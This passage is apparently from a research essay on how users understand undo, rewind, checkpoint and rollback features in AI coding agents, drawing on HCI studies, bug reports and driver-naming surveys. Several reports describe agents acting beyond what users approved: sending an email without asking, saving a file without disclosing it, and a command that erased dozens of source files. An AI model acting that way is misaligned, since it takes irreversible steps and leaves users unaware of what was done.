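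The nine interviews show that people may have no single rule in mind, in which case no fixed undo method would match their expectations every time. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common each preference is. One participant said of Photoshop's history feature, "If you rely on history, you're asking to get burned by it." Participants also avoided depending on undo by putting parts of a picture on separate layers or saving extra copies of the file.

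### When more than one party makes changes

In a shared document, undo could reverse the latest change by anyone, or the latest change by the person who chose undo. Seifried, Rendl and Haller studied people working together at large interactive whiteboards, and their preliminary study found that people instead expected undo to apply to a region of the board.

The researchers then built three versions of regional undo. People preferred the one based on their field of view, while the one that grouped nearby content automatically produced the most errors. Where people were looking apparently indicated what they meant to undo better than the software's analysis of the drawing did.

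*Assessing User Expectations of Undo in a Multi-User CAD Environment* (2016), a Brigham Young University thesis, examines undo in computer-aided design (CAD) software, which engineers use to make digital models of objects. It starts from the premise that expectations of undo may differ when several people share the software. That is a reason to study each setting separately, but it doesn't by itself show what people expect of an agent.

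An agent session also has two parties, but its user often wants to undo the agent's work without disturbing their own, whereas a person at a shared whiteboard may want to undo their own mistake without disturbing anyone else's work. A restore that puts back whole files can't separate the user's changes from the agent's. Even a record of who changed what wouldn't settle the cases where one party built on the other's changes. Dix writes in *Undo and History* that formal analysis of undo for several users confirmed that some "nasty cases" will always remain.

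### Do people know that an email cannot be undone?

One common-sense view is that people understand limits on undo when an action reaches the outside world. According to *UNDO*, part of Alfred Kobsa's UC Irvine course notes on interface design, users easily understand that they can't undo sending an email, but find it hard to understand that they can't undo a local action such as saving or overwriting a document.

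If this is right, agent products need to explain their gaps in local coverage more than they need to explain email. But the notes give no evidence for the claim. It is a teacher's advice to designers, which may well come from experience but doesn't show how many users think this way.

The part about local actions has mixed support. Lenman and Robert's finding that people expect to undo nearly everything fits it, but Dix and colleagues write that only a novice would be surprised that Word can't undo saving a file. That too is the researchers' judgement, not a test result. Both could be right about different users, since experience with a program teaches people some of its limits.

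*Communication, Action and History* (Dix, Mancini and Levialdi, 1997) compares using a computer with shopping, where picking things off a shelf is action and asking an assistant for help is communication. People find it awkward to switch between the two. Undo forces such a switch because users have to stop working and think about what they just did. In Word 6, they had to find their last action in a list of words such as "typing" and "paste".

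The note is an argument from examples and doesn't discuss email or other external effects, so it can't support Kobsa's claim. It does suggest a difficulty with agent checkpoints. Claude Code's rewind menu lists the user's messages, but the changes the user wants to reverse are mostly the agent's, so the user has to remember or work out which actions followed which message.

### Students who delegated an email to an agent

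In the more recent *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can work with files, run commands and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, and twelve had some experience with tools that act for the user, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent. The students worked on a study computer with invented documents and a test email account.

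After each task, the students rated the agent on seven scales from 1 to 5. The table shows average ratings for success, trust and wanting the agent to ask before acting:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
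| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted the agent to get their approval before sending the email significantly more than before any other task, and they trusted it significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule. In their written comments, all 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had explicitly told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought there should be a safeguard before "final actions like sending the email".

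Pochampally and colleagues had classed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, but students were content to let the agent do it without asking. The researchers suggest that the email caused more concern because it was irreversible and another person would see it, but acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. The tasks also differed in what the agent did and in their social consequences. In the assignment check, the agent only recommended which file to submit.

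These results fit the idea that people recognise an email as hard to take back. They don't test it directly, because nobody asked the students to use an undo command or predict what one would do. A student could want to approve an email before it is sent because it might embarrass them, whether or not they thought they could recall it. The students were also young and technically experienced, so their answers may not apply to people who build apps by chat.

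The study contains even less evidence about local limits. Eight of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file in their folder. One complained that OpenClaw had created the file and "failed to mention" it. Their surprise was at an action the agent didn't disclose, and it doesn't show whether they thought they could undo it.

But it does point to a weakness in the claim about email. Knowing that nobody can unsend an email helps only a user who knows that the agent sent one. Someone who asked for a working sign-up form may not realise that the agent sent an email to test it.

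Users also can't always tell what counts as external. A database may seem like part of the app, especially to someone who built the app by chat. Such a user could understand that a rollback won't recall an email and still expect it to restore deleted customer records, which Replit's rollback doesn't do by default.

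## What do the words and icons for going back suggest?

Most of the words products use for going back are interface metaphors, which present an unfamiliar function as something familiar so that people can apply what they already know. Nielsen's *Metaphor in UX Design* describes this as a mapping between a familiar "source domain" and a new "target domain". For `/rewind`, the source is a tape and the target is a session with an agent.

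### How people reason from a metaphor

Erickson (1990) writes in *Working with Interface Metaphors* that people use metaphors as models, so a metaphor that suggests an incorrect model can cause trouble. For example, most Macintosh users think dragging a document's icon to another folder moves the document, when the computer only moves a pointer to it. That mistake is harmless because the user still looks in the right folder. A wrong belief about a restore can do more damage, for example if the user stops worrying about a database that still contains the agent's changes.

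Frank Halasz and Tom Moran had already argued in the early 1980s that even the word "file" was harmful, because people's picture of a file necessarily differs from the model built into the computer. Gentner and Nielsen (1996) list three classic problems with metaphors, using the idea that a word processor is like a typewriter:

- The new thing has features that the familiar one lacks. Someone thinking of a typewriter wouldn't look for a command that replaces one word with another throughout a document.
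- The familiar thing has features that the new one lacks. A typewriter can fill in a paper form that arrived in the post.
- Both have a feature, but it works differently. Spaces, tabs and line breaks behave very differently on a typewriter and in a word processor.

Their example of the Macintosh trash can resembles the problem with restores. The computer kept separate trash for each disk but displayed it all in one can, so users who emptied the can to make room on a floppy disk also deleted the discarded files on their hard disk. A restore command can hide separate stores in the same way, since the files, the conversation and the database may all seem to belong to one project. However, a restore often affects less than the user intended, rather than more.

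In *Metaphor in Diagrams*, Blackwell (1998) tested the effects of metaphors in a series of experiments on diagrams. Metaphors helped people remember what the parts of a new diagram meant, but barely improved their performance on comprehension tasks. People who made up their own metaphors gained as much as those who were given one. If metaphors do so little to help people understand a system, they may also do little to mislead them. However, the longest experiment lasted two hours, and participants had instructions and a diagram to work from. Someone looking at a one-word command has much less information, so the word may matter more.

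For *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) built three AI writing tools with the same functions but different metaphors, presenting one as an agent, one as a tool and one as magic. They interviewed 18 writers, half of them professionals, and found that the tool metaphor shifted where writers expected to have control. The three also differed in their controls and pictures, so the study doesn't show the effect of wording alone.

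*Comparing Design Metaphors and User-Driven Metaphors for Interaction Design* (Bullock, Landay and Bernstein, 2026) compares the metaphors on the websites of ChatGPT, Twitter and YouTube with 554 metaphors from users. ChatGPT's site had called it a "superassistant", but users rated a tool for work as closest to their experience, at 4.36 out of 5, followed by an encyclopedia, a toolbox and a library. For all three services, none of the five top-rated descriptions used the main word of a metaphor from the company's site. The researchers asked about people's overall experience, not how they thought particular functions worked, but the results suggest that users may think of an agent's restore function in terms the designer didn't intend.

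### What each word could suggest

Neither study tested words such as "rewind". Comparing each word with its source shows what users could infer from it, but not what they do infer.

**Rewind** comes from tape, where rewinding changes the position and leaves the recording intact. A user could infer that rewinding an agent is a safe way to look around and that they can always go forward again. They would be wrong when a restore overwrites files, as with the user's corrected phone number in the sign-up form. A film on tape also keeps its sound and picture together, which might lead a user to expect the files and the conversation to go back together, but in Kiro's terminal they don't. A tape plays the same thing every time, while an agent that starts again from an earlier point may do something different.

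The comparison to tape could also lead users to infer, correctly, that going back doesn't undo external effects, just as rewinding a wedding video doesn't undo the wedding. But "rewind" is compatible with two views of the session. A user who thinks of the session as a recording of what the agent did would expect a sent email to stay sent, while one who thinks of it as the events themselves might not.

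People may associate the word **checkpoint** with at least two things, video games and crash recovery. Loading a save in a video game normally restores the whole game world, including the player's possessions and the state of every door and enemy. Someone who thinks of games could expect a checkpoint to restore an app's files and data together, but Replit's default rollback doesn't do that. A programmer who thinks of crash recovery might expect a checkpoint to restore running programs too, but coding agents' checkpoints don't usually cover them.

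**Restore** suggests a backup. A user could infer that the product copied the whole project and can recover any deleted file. Both inferences can be wrong in Claude Code, which backs up only the files that its editing tools change. It also deletes these copies within weeks by default, while many people keep backups for years. Users would be right to expect, though, that restoring an old copy of a file replaces the newer version.

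**Time travel** suggests the widest reversal, since in fiction the whole world goes back. The traveller usually remembers a future that nobody else has seen yet. Restoring a conversation does almost the opposite, because the agent loses its record of an email it sent while the recipients still remember it. A LangGraph replay doesn't take the world back either, because the repeated steps run in the present, with any changes from the earlier run still in place.

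**Undo** is familiar from documents, where it usually reverses one recent change and has a matching redo. Users could expect the same small step from an agent. Aider's `/undo` comes fairly close, since it discards one saved edit, but OpenDev's can also reverse changes the user made by hand. Users also have a reason to expect limits, because undo in a word processor has never affected anything outside the program. Salon (2000) told its readers that some actions, such as sending email, are inherently impossible to undo.

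**Rollback** comes from databases. A database can group changes into a transaction, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. If something goes wrong before the transaction is final, the database undoes all of it, usually before other users have seen any of the changes. A person who knows this could expect an agent's rollback to be all or nothing, and to happen before the changes affect anyone. Both expectations can be wrong, because an agent's changes take effect as it works. But software teams also use "rollback" for putting an earlier version of a program back into service, which often leaves the data alone. An engineer thinking of that meaning would not be surprised by Replit's default.

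### What the icons could suggest

Many programs use an arrow curving anticlockwise for undo, often beside its mirror image for redo. A user could therefore infer that clicking the arrow goes back one step and that they can redo the step afterwards. Similar arrows can also mean restarting something or rotating a picture to the left. Cursor's back arrow appears beside an earlier message, and its position is more informative than its shape because it shows how far back the restore will go, though not which changes it will reverse.

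A clock with an anticlockwise arrow around it often stands for a history, such as a list of web pages or earlier versions of a document. Apple uses a version of it for its backup program, Time Machine. A user could reasonably expect such an icon to open something they can browse without changing anything. That expectation would be wrong if an agent product used the icon for a button that immediately restored a checkpoint.

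The September 2025 version of LangChain's *Time Travel* has a stopwatch icon beside its title, although a stopwatch measures time and doesn't turn it back. The heading "Replaying" has the looping arrows that music players use for repeat. The arrows fit the function better than the heading does, because they suggest that something will run again. "Forking" has the crossed arrows of the shuffle button, which could suggest a random order to someone who knows the symbol from music. The guide is for developers, who have the text next to the icons.

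These readings all come from how other programs use the symbols, not from tests of agent products. People may also misunderstand familiar symbols. Blackwell cites research by Martin and Jones, who found that people's memory of common symbols such as road signs is surprisingly inaccurate. People come up with their own explanation for why a sign looks as it does, then remember the sign in a way that fits that explanation. Someone who has seen an undo arrow thousands of times may have their own idea of what it will undo.

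### Earlier computers that went back in time

Jun Rekimoto's "Time-Machine Computing", from 1999, used the idea of time travel to help people find things. In its experimental desktop, TimeScape, people could leave documents on the screen or remove them at any time. Rekimoto's laboratory, Sony CSL, describes an imaginary dial that takes the user back to the day when a document was on the desktop. The other items from that day would help the user remember what they had been doing. The purpose was to find something in the past, not to cancel what had happened since.

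Windows System Restore saves some system files and the Windows registry, a database of settings, so that users can get a computer working again after a faulty installation. Microsoft says it doesn't affect personal data files. Unlike most agent labels, the name includes what is being restored, the "system", but users still have to know that this doesn't include their documents.

Explaining a label can introduce another misleading comparison. Syracuse University's *System Restore* help page says the tool works much like the undo command in Microsoft Word, then says it won't affect Word documents. Microsoft's rule that the tool leaves personal files alone also has exceptions. Winhelponline's *Does System Restore Delete My Files?* explains that the tool decides what to restore or remove by file type, wherever the file is stored. If someone keeps personal data in an INI file, a type normally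 used for settings, System Restore may delete it, so even a user who knows the rule could lose a personal file.

The closest precedent for agent checkpoints is an email server with an undo function for the people who run it. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, call its three steps rewind, repair and replay. Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter incorrectly and the server starts losing mail. The operator would then:

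1. Rewind the whole server, from the operating system to the mailboxes, to a point before the mistake.
2. Repair the filter.
3. Replay the mail deliveries and the users' actions since that point, so that the corrected filter can process them.

The replay uses a record of what each user meant to do, such as delete a particular message, instead of copying back the results of the faulty run. This lets the server keep people's later work, which an ordinary restore from backup would lose.

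But the users have been reading their mail in the meantime. If the corrected filter blocks a message someone has already read, the message disappears from their mailbox. Brown and Patterson compare this to the time-travel paradoxes in science fiction. Their system records what users have seen and checks it against the result of the replay. If a message is missing or altered, the system usually puts an apology in the mailbox, describing the change and the reason for it. It ignores messages that newly appear, since the repair is meant to recover lost mail.

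Brown and Patterson believed users would accept these changes if the system explained them well enough. They pointed to virus filters, which already replaced suspicious messages with a note, but this is an analogy, not a test with users. Explaining changes would be harder in agent products, because the email server controlled the mailboxes and could add an explanation to them, whereas an agent that has emailed a team can usually only send another email.

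The system also delays some outputs so that an operator can still change them. If the server can't deliver a message, it immediately notifies the sender that it will keep trying, typically for four hours, before reporting a final failure. An operator who fixes the problem within that time can still have the message delivered. After the final report, a replay won't deliver the message, because the sender may already have acted on the failure report.

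A tape can be wound forward again after it is rewound, but Brown and Patterson had to build this ability into their system. On their storage equipment, restoring an old snapshot destroyed all the later ones, so an operator who rewound too far couldn't go forward again. They worked around this by copying the old snapshot into the current state and keeping the others.

The 2003 paper likens the system to undo in word processors, but an earlier slide from Patterson, *Support Operator Trial and Error?*, had described it as "no ordinary word processor undo!" and as undo meeting time travel. *Rewind, Repair, Replay* acknowledged that the boundary between changes the system could recover from and changes it couldn't was hard to define. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later evaluated the system with human participants, but they measured how much it improved dependability, not what people thought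 "rewind" meant.

Apple's Time Machine brought the time travel metaphor to ordinary computer users. Apple (2006) announced it as a way to back up and restore "everything on your Mac", and Apple (2007) scheduled the operating system that included it for release on 26 October 2007. Unlike System Restore, it covered personal files as well as the operating system. Users could restore a whole disk or a single file, according to eWeek's *Apples Mac OS X Leopard*. Channel Insider reported that the recovery window had a timeline down one side and two floating arrows.

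With Time Machine, a person can look through earlier versions of a folder and restore one file without changing anything else. Someone used to this could expect to inspect an agent's checkpoint before deciding what to restore. Many agents instead replace the current files as soon as the user confirms the restore.

### Do practised users still notice the metaphor?

This analysis may put too much weight on where the words come from. Many programmers have never used a tape recorder and may treat `/rewind` as just the name of a command. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) quotes the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, who says a metaphor dies when it becomes so common that "we forget it is a metaphor". Blackwell reports anecdotal evidence that many people outside the computer industry thought "Windows" was an arbitrary trade name and didn't connect it with looking through a window. Gentner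 and Nielsen expected later generations to learn from computers instead of offices, which would make comparisons with office equipment less useful.

If the metaphor is dead, people won't infer that a restore works like a tape. But they still have to learn what the command means, most likely from other software, which can also mislead them.

The objection is plausible for programmers at a terminal, who know "restore" and "rollback" as technical terms. But what they have learned about `/rewind` in Claude Code can still mislead them in Kiro, even if they never think of a tape. Blackwell describes a study by Payne (1988) in which metaphors helped people remember a command language, but systematic and consistent commands helped more. Programmers who switch between agents might therefore benefit more from labels that mean the same thing in every agent than from a better metaphor.

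Developers who build agents may know "time travel" from debugging tools that record a program as it runs and let them step backwards through the recording to find faults. Going back in such a recording doesn't normally contact outside services again. LangChain also presents time travel as a set of debugging techniques, but its replay can repeat a payment or an email. A developer who reads the term in its technical sense could therefore wrongly assume that a replay is harmless.

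Staff who run agents for large companies have often worked with backups. When a backup company such as Rubrik offers to "rewind" an agent, they may think of restoring a server or a database from a copy. They probably know that restoring a backup can't unsend an email. They could still overestimate how many of their employer's systems the product covers, especially since many business backups are meant to cover entire machines.

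The objection is weakest for people who build apps by chat. They may not know the technical meaning of "rollback", and Replit's comparison with save points in a video game gives them a live metaphor. Someone who built a shop app could expect a rollback to revert the products and orders along with the code.

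## What happens when people rely on a partial restore?

Someone who expects a rollback to revert a shop's products and orders may not discover until afterwards that it didn't. The main evidence about what happens in practice comes from Hapuarachchi, who searched for public reports of people using agents' recovery features after something went wrong.

### Public reports of recovery

The study covers 50 systems: 26 coding-agent harnesses, 12 open-source runtimes for long-running agents, and 12 research systems. Hapuarachchi looked for eight recovery mechanisms in each. Two, rollback and resuming from a checkpoint, are restores. The others are retries, compensation, checks on the agent's work, human approval, sandboxes, and logs detailed enough to help with a repair.

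Hapuarachchi fixed the grading rules before searching for evidence, and AI agents then did most of the work. Two agents, one using Claude Opus 5.5 and the other GPT-6 Astra, each graded all 400 combinations of system and mechanism on a scale from no evidence to a report of someone using the mechanism in a real run. Feature requests and general remarks about habits didn't count as real use. The two agents agreed on 298 grades. AI agents settled the disagreements without knowing which model had given which grade, and Hapuarachchi checked every final grade against the evidence. No second person graded the reports independently.

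The search found reports of real use for 128 of the combinations. The mechanism fully recovered the run in 19 of them, partly recovered it in 54 and failed in 45. The outcome was unclear in the other 10.

| Mechanism | Reports of real use | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Retries, checks and sandboxes together | 39 | 3 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
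| Logs | 25 | 7 |
| Compensation | 0 | 0 |

The other 26 checkpoint reports divide evenly between partial recovery and failure. In typical ones, users could resume a session only after deleting leftover lock files by hand, or the session came back without its settings. Recovery from logs went better because people could read them, work out what had happened and repair the damage themselves. No coding harness offered a way to compensate for an external effect such as a payment.

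These figures are not failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 combinations the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, which people open when something breaks. Suppose 10 of 10,000 restores fail. If five of the affected users open an issue and one satisfied user writes a blog post, the public record will contain five failures and one success, although 99.9% of the restores worked. The study also records only one outcome for each combination, however many people have used that mechanism.

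Comparing the mechanisms with each other is risky for the same reason. A user who reports some other fault might mention that a log helped, but few people would open an issue to say that undo worked.

Other failures never reach the public record because nobody notices them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts and presented 73 experienced users with scenarios in which an agent departed from what its user wanted. Participants thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice. Neither the Reddit posts nor participants' unprompted memories reliably showed how common each failure was. The study isn't about restores, but a restore that silently leaves some of the agent's changes in place is probably easier to miss than one that deletes a file.

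### Restores that bring back too little

Hapuarachchi describes a user of Kilo Code, another coding agent, who found that "revert" undid the main agent's edits but not its subagents'. In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, a Cursor user reported the same problem in a version from March 2026 and had to remove the remaining changes with Git. Cursor replied that this was a known issue.

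The word "revert" doesn't indicate whose edits it covers, so a user could reasonably assume it covers all of them. But Cursor treated the gap in coverage as a fault, which a more precise label would have described without fixing. Anthropic, by contrast, documents the same gap in Claude Code, so a user surprised by it there has probably relied on the menu's "Restore code" label without reading the documentation.

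A more serious loss involved Antigravity, Google's coding environment for agents. _Z11, in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, reports that the agent ran a Python command to edit many files at once. The command opened each file for writing before reading it, which erased the contents it was supposed to edit and damaged about 54 files. The user then chose "Undo changes up to this point", which had no visible effect and gave no error message. They recovered the project from Git but lost the work they hadn't committed. The behaviour they expected included "Make Undo reliable, or clearly report why restoration failed."

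That label makes no exception for changes made by commands. If Antigravity backs up only the edits made with its editing tools, as Claude Code does, the label best explains the surprise. A bug is also possible, and the person who answered on Google's forum couldn't reproduce the problem. In either case, if Antigravity had reported that nothing was restored, the user would have known to look for another way to recover.

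A user of Google AI Studio, a website for building apps with Google's models, stated the expectation most directly, writing that "restoring an earlier version should completely remove the subsequent changes". In *Restoration problem in Google AI studio*, the user describes moving a project from Supabase to Firebase, two services that can store an app's data, and then changing their mind. They restored a version from the day before the move and kept working. When they later sent the project to GitHub, it still included some of the Firebase changes.

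The label is a plausible cause here, because an earlier "version" of a project sounds like the whole project. But a fault in the transfer to GitHub could have had the same result.

### Restores that take away too much

Hapuarachchi also describes an Aider user who ran `/undo` on a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work. According to Aider, the tool commits any changes the user has already made to a file before editing it, which should protect those changes if the user undoes the edit. OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, a guide to how several agents implement undo, describes the same step in Aider's code. The loss therefore looks more like a bug, or a case the safeguard missed, than a misunderstanding of the word "undo".

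In October 2025, a Cursor user lost work without choosing a restore command. They edited an earlier message, and Cursor removed every code change made since that message. According to *Editing a previous chat message in agent mode wipes work without warning*, they had meant "to tweak and run again on the CURRENT code". Cursor replied that the behaviour was intentional but acknowledged that it had not asked for confirmation. The user said editing a message had worked differently a few days earlier. No label could have misled them, because they hadn't selected anything called restore or rewind, but they needed a warning before Cursor removed the changes.

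The Claude Code case is issue 64615 in the product's public tracker. */rewind deleted my code*, a page by the maker of a free safety add-on, describes the complaint. Anthropic says that pressing Escape twice on an empty prompt opens the rewind menu. After the user picks a message, the first option is "Restore code and conversation", with no preview of the edits it will discard. Someone who opens the menu by accident and keeps pressing Enter can lose work they wanted.

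The loss happens because that action has no preview, even though its label is accurate and Anthropic documents what it does. Claude Code saves nothing that would allow a redo, so uncommitted edits may be gone for good. The page's author has an interest in stressing the danger, but the page also lists what users can still recover.

In other cases users understood the label correctly and the software was wrong. *Bug Report* describes an Antigravity user who clicked a "Restore" icon and saw a dialogue box offering to delete files that the agent had changed. The user expected the files' contents to return to "exactly how they were at that specific turn". Google later replied that the problem should be resolved. In *Undo changes deleted entire repo*, a Cursor user whose whole project disappeared gave the expected behaviour as "Undo never deletes the repo". The user spent a couple of hours recovering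 the project.

In several of these cases, users lost less work because they could recover whatever they had committed to Git. In *Cursor needs a clearer revert workflow, especially when using Multitask*, Cursor advises users to commit more often, especially before starting parallel tasks, which can overwrite each other's work. People who build apps by chat may not know how to commit, so they could lose more from the same mistake.

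### Can an undo that nearly always works cause errors?

Dix and colleagues argued in 1996 that it can. Their example comes from Word 5.1, where undo worked after most actions. But if someone accidentally deleted some text and then switched to outline view before noticing, the undo command was unavailable. They suppose that undo works 99% of the time, and reason as follows:

1. Users get used to undo working.
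2. They explore more freely, trying things they would otherwise have avoided or checked first.
3. They therefore do more things that need undoing.
4. Some of those fall within the 1% that undo can't reverse, including errors that more careful users would never have made.

A Cursor user says in *Keep / Undo buttons missing and “Discard to checkpoint” not reverting changes* that they "lost some valuable code based on lazy experimentation" when going back to a checkpoint didn't work, which fits this account. Cursor blamed a bug in how the editor displayed changes. Products also encourage this reliance. Kiro describes checkpoints as a safety net that lets users "confidently explore multiple approaches", then warns that it doesn't track changes made outside the agent.

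Dix and colleagues call undo "extremely useful", even in basic forms. How much would errors have to rise before a partial restore left people worse off than they would be without undo?

Suppose people would make 100 errors without a restore and recover from none of them. With a restore, they take more risks and make k times as many errors. The restore reverses a share c of these, so the number left is 100k(1 − c). That is more than 100 only if:

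k > 1/(1 − c)

At 99% coverage, errors would have to rise more than a hundredfold. At 50% coverage, they would only have to more than double.

The claim Dix and colleagues make needs a much smaller increase in errors. At 99% coverage, one of the original 100 errors is of a kind the restore can't reverse. If errors rise fivefold, there are five such errors, and four of them wouldn't have happened without the restore. But the number left unrecovered still falls from 100 to five.

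Counting errors in this way treats a lost paragraph and a deleted customer database as equally bad. With agents, the changes a restore misses include payments, emails and live data, which can be the costliest. Suppose an unrecovered error costs 1 if it is of a kind the restore covers and v if it isn't. Without a restore, the average cost of an error is c + (1 − c)v. With one, the cost for each original error is k(1 − c)v. The total cost therefore rises if:

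k > 1 + c/((1 − c)v)

The table shows how many times as many errors people would have to make before a restore increased the total cost:

| Coverage | Uncovered errors cost the same | Cost 10 times as much | Cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 10.9 | 1.99 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.9 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.1 | 1.01 |

If the errors a restore misses are 100 times as costly, even 99% coverage makes people worse off once their errors double.

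This calculation assumes that using the restore has no downside and that people become equally careless about everything. Someone who knew exactly what a restore covered could take extra risks only where it worked, so all their additional errors would be reversible and the restore would still reduce the total harm. The harm comes from extra errors that the restore can't undo, so it matters whether a label leads people to overestimate what the restore covers.

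People can also lose work when they undo too much by accident and can't redo it. Dix and colleagues imagine a Word 6 user who scrolls too far down the undo list and ends up with a blank page. The user reaches for redo but accidentally touches the space bar, which rules out redo and can lose as many as 100 actions. The Cursor user in *I just mistakenly clicked the UNDO ALL button* had a similar problem, expecting "a redo all button" and finding there wasn't one. Dix and colleagues suggest asking users to confirm the result of a large undo before it becomes permanent.

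### Do people plan less when mistakes are easy to reverse?

The size of k has to be measured by experiment. O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, gave people a puzzle and changed only how hard undo was to use. When undo was harder to use, people planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. In two further experiments, with a sliding-tile puzzle and an office administration task, a delay after each action had the same effects.

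Waldron, Patrick and colleagues (2006) measured a similar change in *Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind*. They asked 72 psychology students to rearrange coloured blocks on a grid until they matched a target pattern. Some students moved a block by pressing an arrow key, while others had to type a command, which took about 2.5 seconds longer per move.

| Average per puzzle | Arrow key | Typed command |
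|---|---|---|
| Moves | 44.58 | 35.79 |
| Times a student wrongly declared the puzzle finished | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Students with the easier controls made about 1.8 times as many errors but finished sooner. If restores had the same effect on people who use agents, k would be about 1.8. That is far below the 100 needed at 99% coverage when all errors are equally harmful, but above the 1.1 needed at 50% coverage when uncovered errors do ten times as much harm. This is only a rough guide, because the experiment changed the effort required for every move rather than the effort required to undo one, and the students could correct their errors.

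Deliberately slowing recovery would not necessarily help. In *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer* (Seven, Boehm and Watson, 1971), 20 people solved a planning problem, and some were locked out of the computer after each set of results. Those locked out for five minutes did better work in less time than those with free access, but an eight-minute wait was disruptive, especially for experienced users.

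How people are encouraged to plan matters too. *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead* (Chambers, 2006) found that forcing people to specify three moves in advance didn't improve their performance on a sliding-tile puzzle and may have made it worse. A scoreboard that rewarded planning led to more efficient solutions, and people took no longer overall.

*Undoing in human planning* also provides direct evidence that undo helps. Participants tried to connect as many dots as possible on a map without exceeding a fixed length of line. On some trials they could take back as many actions as they liked, which the researchers found beneficial. Trying something and reversing it can be a good way to plan when the consequences are hard to work out beforehand.

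Evidence on agents is less direct. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) tested whether people would use a chat agent less for riskier operations on stored records. It classed creating and reading records as low-risk, and updating and deleting them as riskier. How much people used the agent depended more on the person than on the operation. The researchers suggest that people may respond to risk by using an agent more carefully instead of less often. This would fit Pochampally and colleagues' finding that students were happy to delegate but wanted to approve an email before the agent sent it.

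Neither study compared people who had a restore command with people who didn't, so neither can show whether having one makes users of agents less careful. The puzzle experiments may not settle this either, because people solving a puzzle deal only with their own mistakes, while an agent's user also has to deal with the agent's. Careful planning can't prevent every unexpected edit, and a restore is useful for reversing the ones it covers. Users can still write clearer instructions, read a command before approving it and check the result. Having a restore could make them less likely to do these things, even for a payment or a database change that it won't reverse.

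## Does the name of a feature change what people expect of it?

Nobody seems to have tested whether the name of an agent checkpoint feature changes what people expect of it. Searches of preprints in late 2026 found no experiment that gave people the same restore feature under different labels and compared their expectations. One could still exist elsewhere, such as in a company's unpublished research.

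Papers on agent recovery touch on this question but don't study it directly. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an undo command doesn't justify letting an agent act on its own, but their experiments test whether recovery works, not what people take "undo" to mean. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a rollback dialogue designed to prevent a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility". The dialogue's designers evidently think a rollback control can create that illusion, but it's unclear whether the control's label contributes to it. The best evidence on how names affect expectations comes from cars.

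### Drivers who heard only a name

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a nationally representative 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers. Each driver answered questions about two names picked at random from five: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, and Traffic Jam Assist, which both Audi and Acura used. All five systems could steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver had to stay attentive. Drivers heard the names without the car brands or any description (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety [IIHS], *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019).

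Of the drivers asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought they could safely take a nap, compared with 3% for the others. "Autopilot" had the highest percentage for every behaviour in the survey, and the other four names differed less from one another.

The names also misled drivers about how the systems compared. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that didn't warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. Yet drivers were less likely to think hands-free driving was safe with Super Cruise than with a system that told them to keep hold of the wheel. Someone comparing agents by their labels could make a similar mistake. LangGraph's "time travel" suggests a wider reversal than Claude Code's "Restore code",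 but it doesn't restore any files.

Leaving out the brands doesn't completely isolate the effect of the word. Many drivers had probably heard of Tesla's Autopilot, which was involved in fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018, and some of their answers may reflect what they knew about the car. The survey also asked people what was safe but didn't observe how they drove.

### A name that came with its own sales pitch

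In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) observed 90 people driving a Cadillac with Super Cruise for about 31 miles on a motorway. None of them had used a partially automated driving system before. The researchers covered the car's logos and told half the drivers that the system was called "DriveAssist" and the other half that it was called "AutonoDrive".

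The name was only one of the differences. Each driver first learned about the system from a booklet, a video or a demonstration. The DriveAssist versions stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, and the booklet showed a driver with hands resting near the wheel. The AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with their hands behind their head. The AutonoDrive video had an energetic narrator who rushed through the limitations in a flat voice. Both versions contained the same safety information, and neither contained anything false.

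| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Time with hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, all samples | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all samples | 54% | 70% |
| Knew after the drive that the system didn't respond to cars beside it | 84% | 44% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% | 42% |

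Singer and Jenness say they can't tell how much of this came from the name. The photographs or the narrator's tone could have produced the same results on their own. The last row of the table shows only that many people found the name itself exaggerated. The AutonoDrive group still overestimated the system, so noticing that a name oversells a product may not stop people from overestimating it.

Before driving, all but two of the 90 participants correctly said that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over. They made mistakes on more specific points, such as whether the car would avoid a deer walking towards the lane. Similarly, an agent's user could know that a restore has limits but not that it leaves out files changed by a shell command.

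### Different words for software and AI

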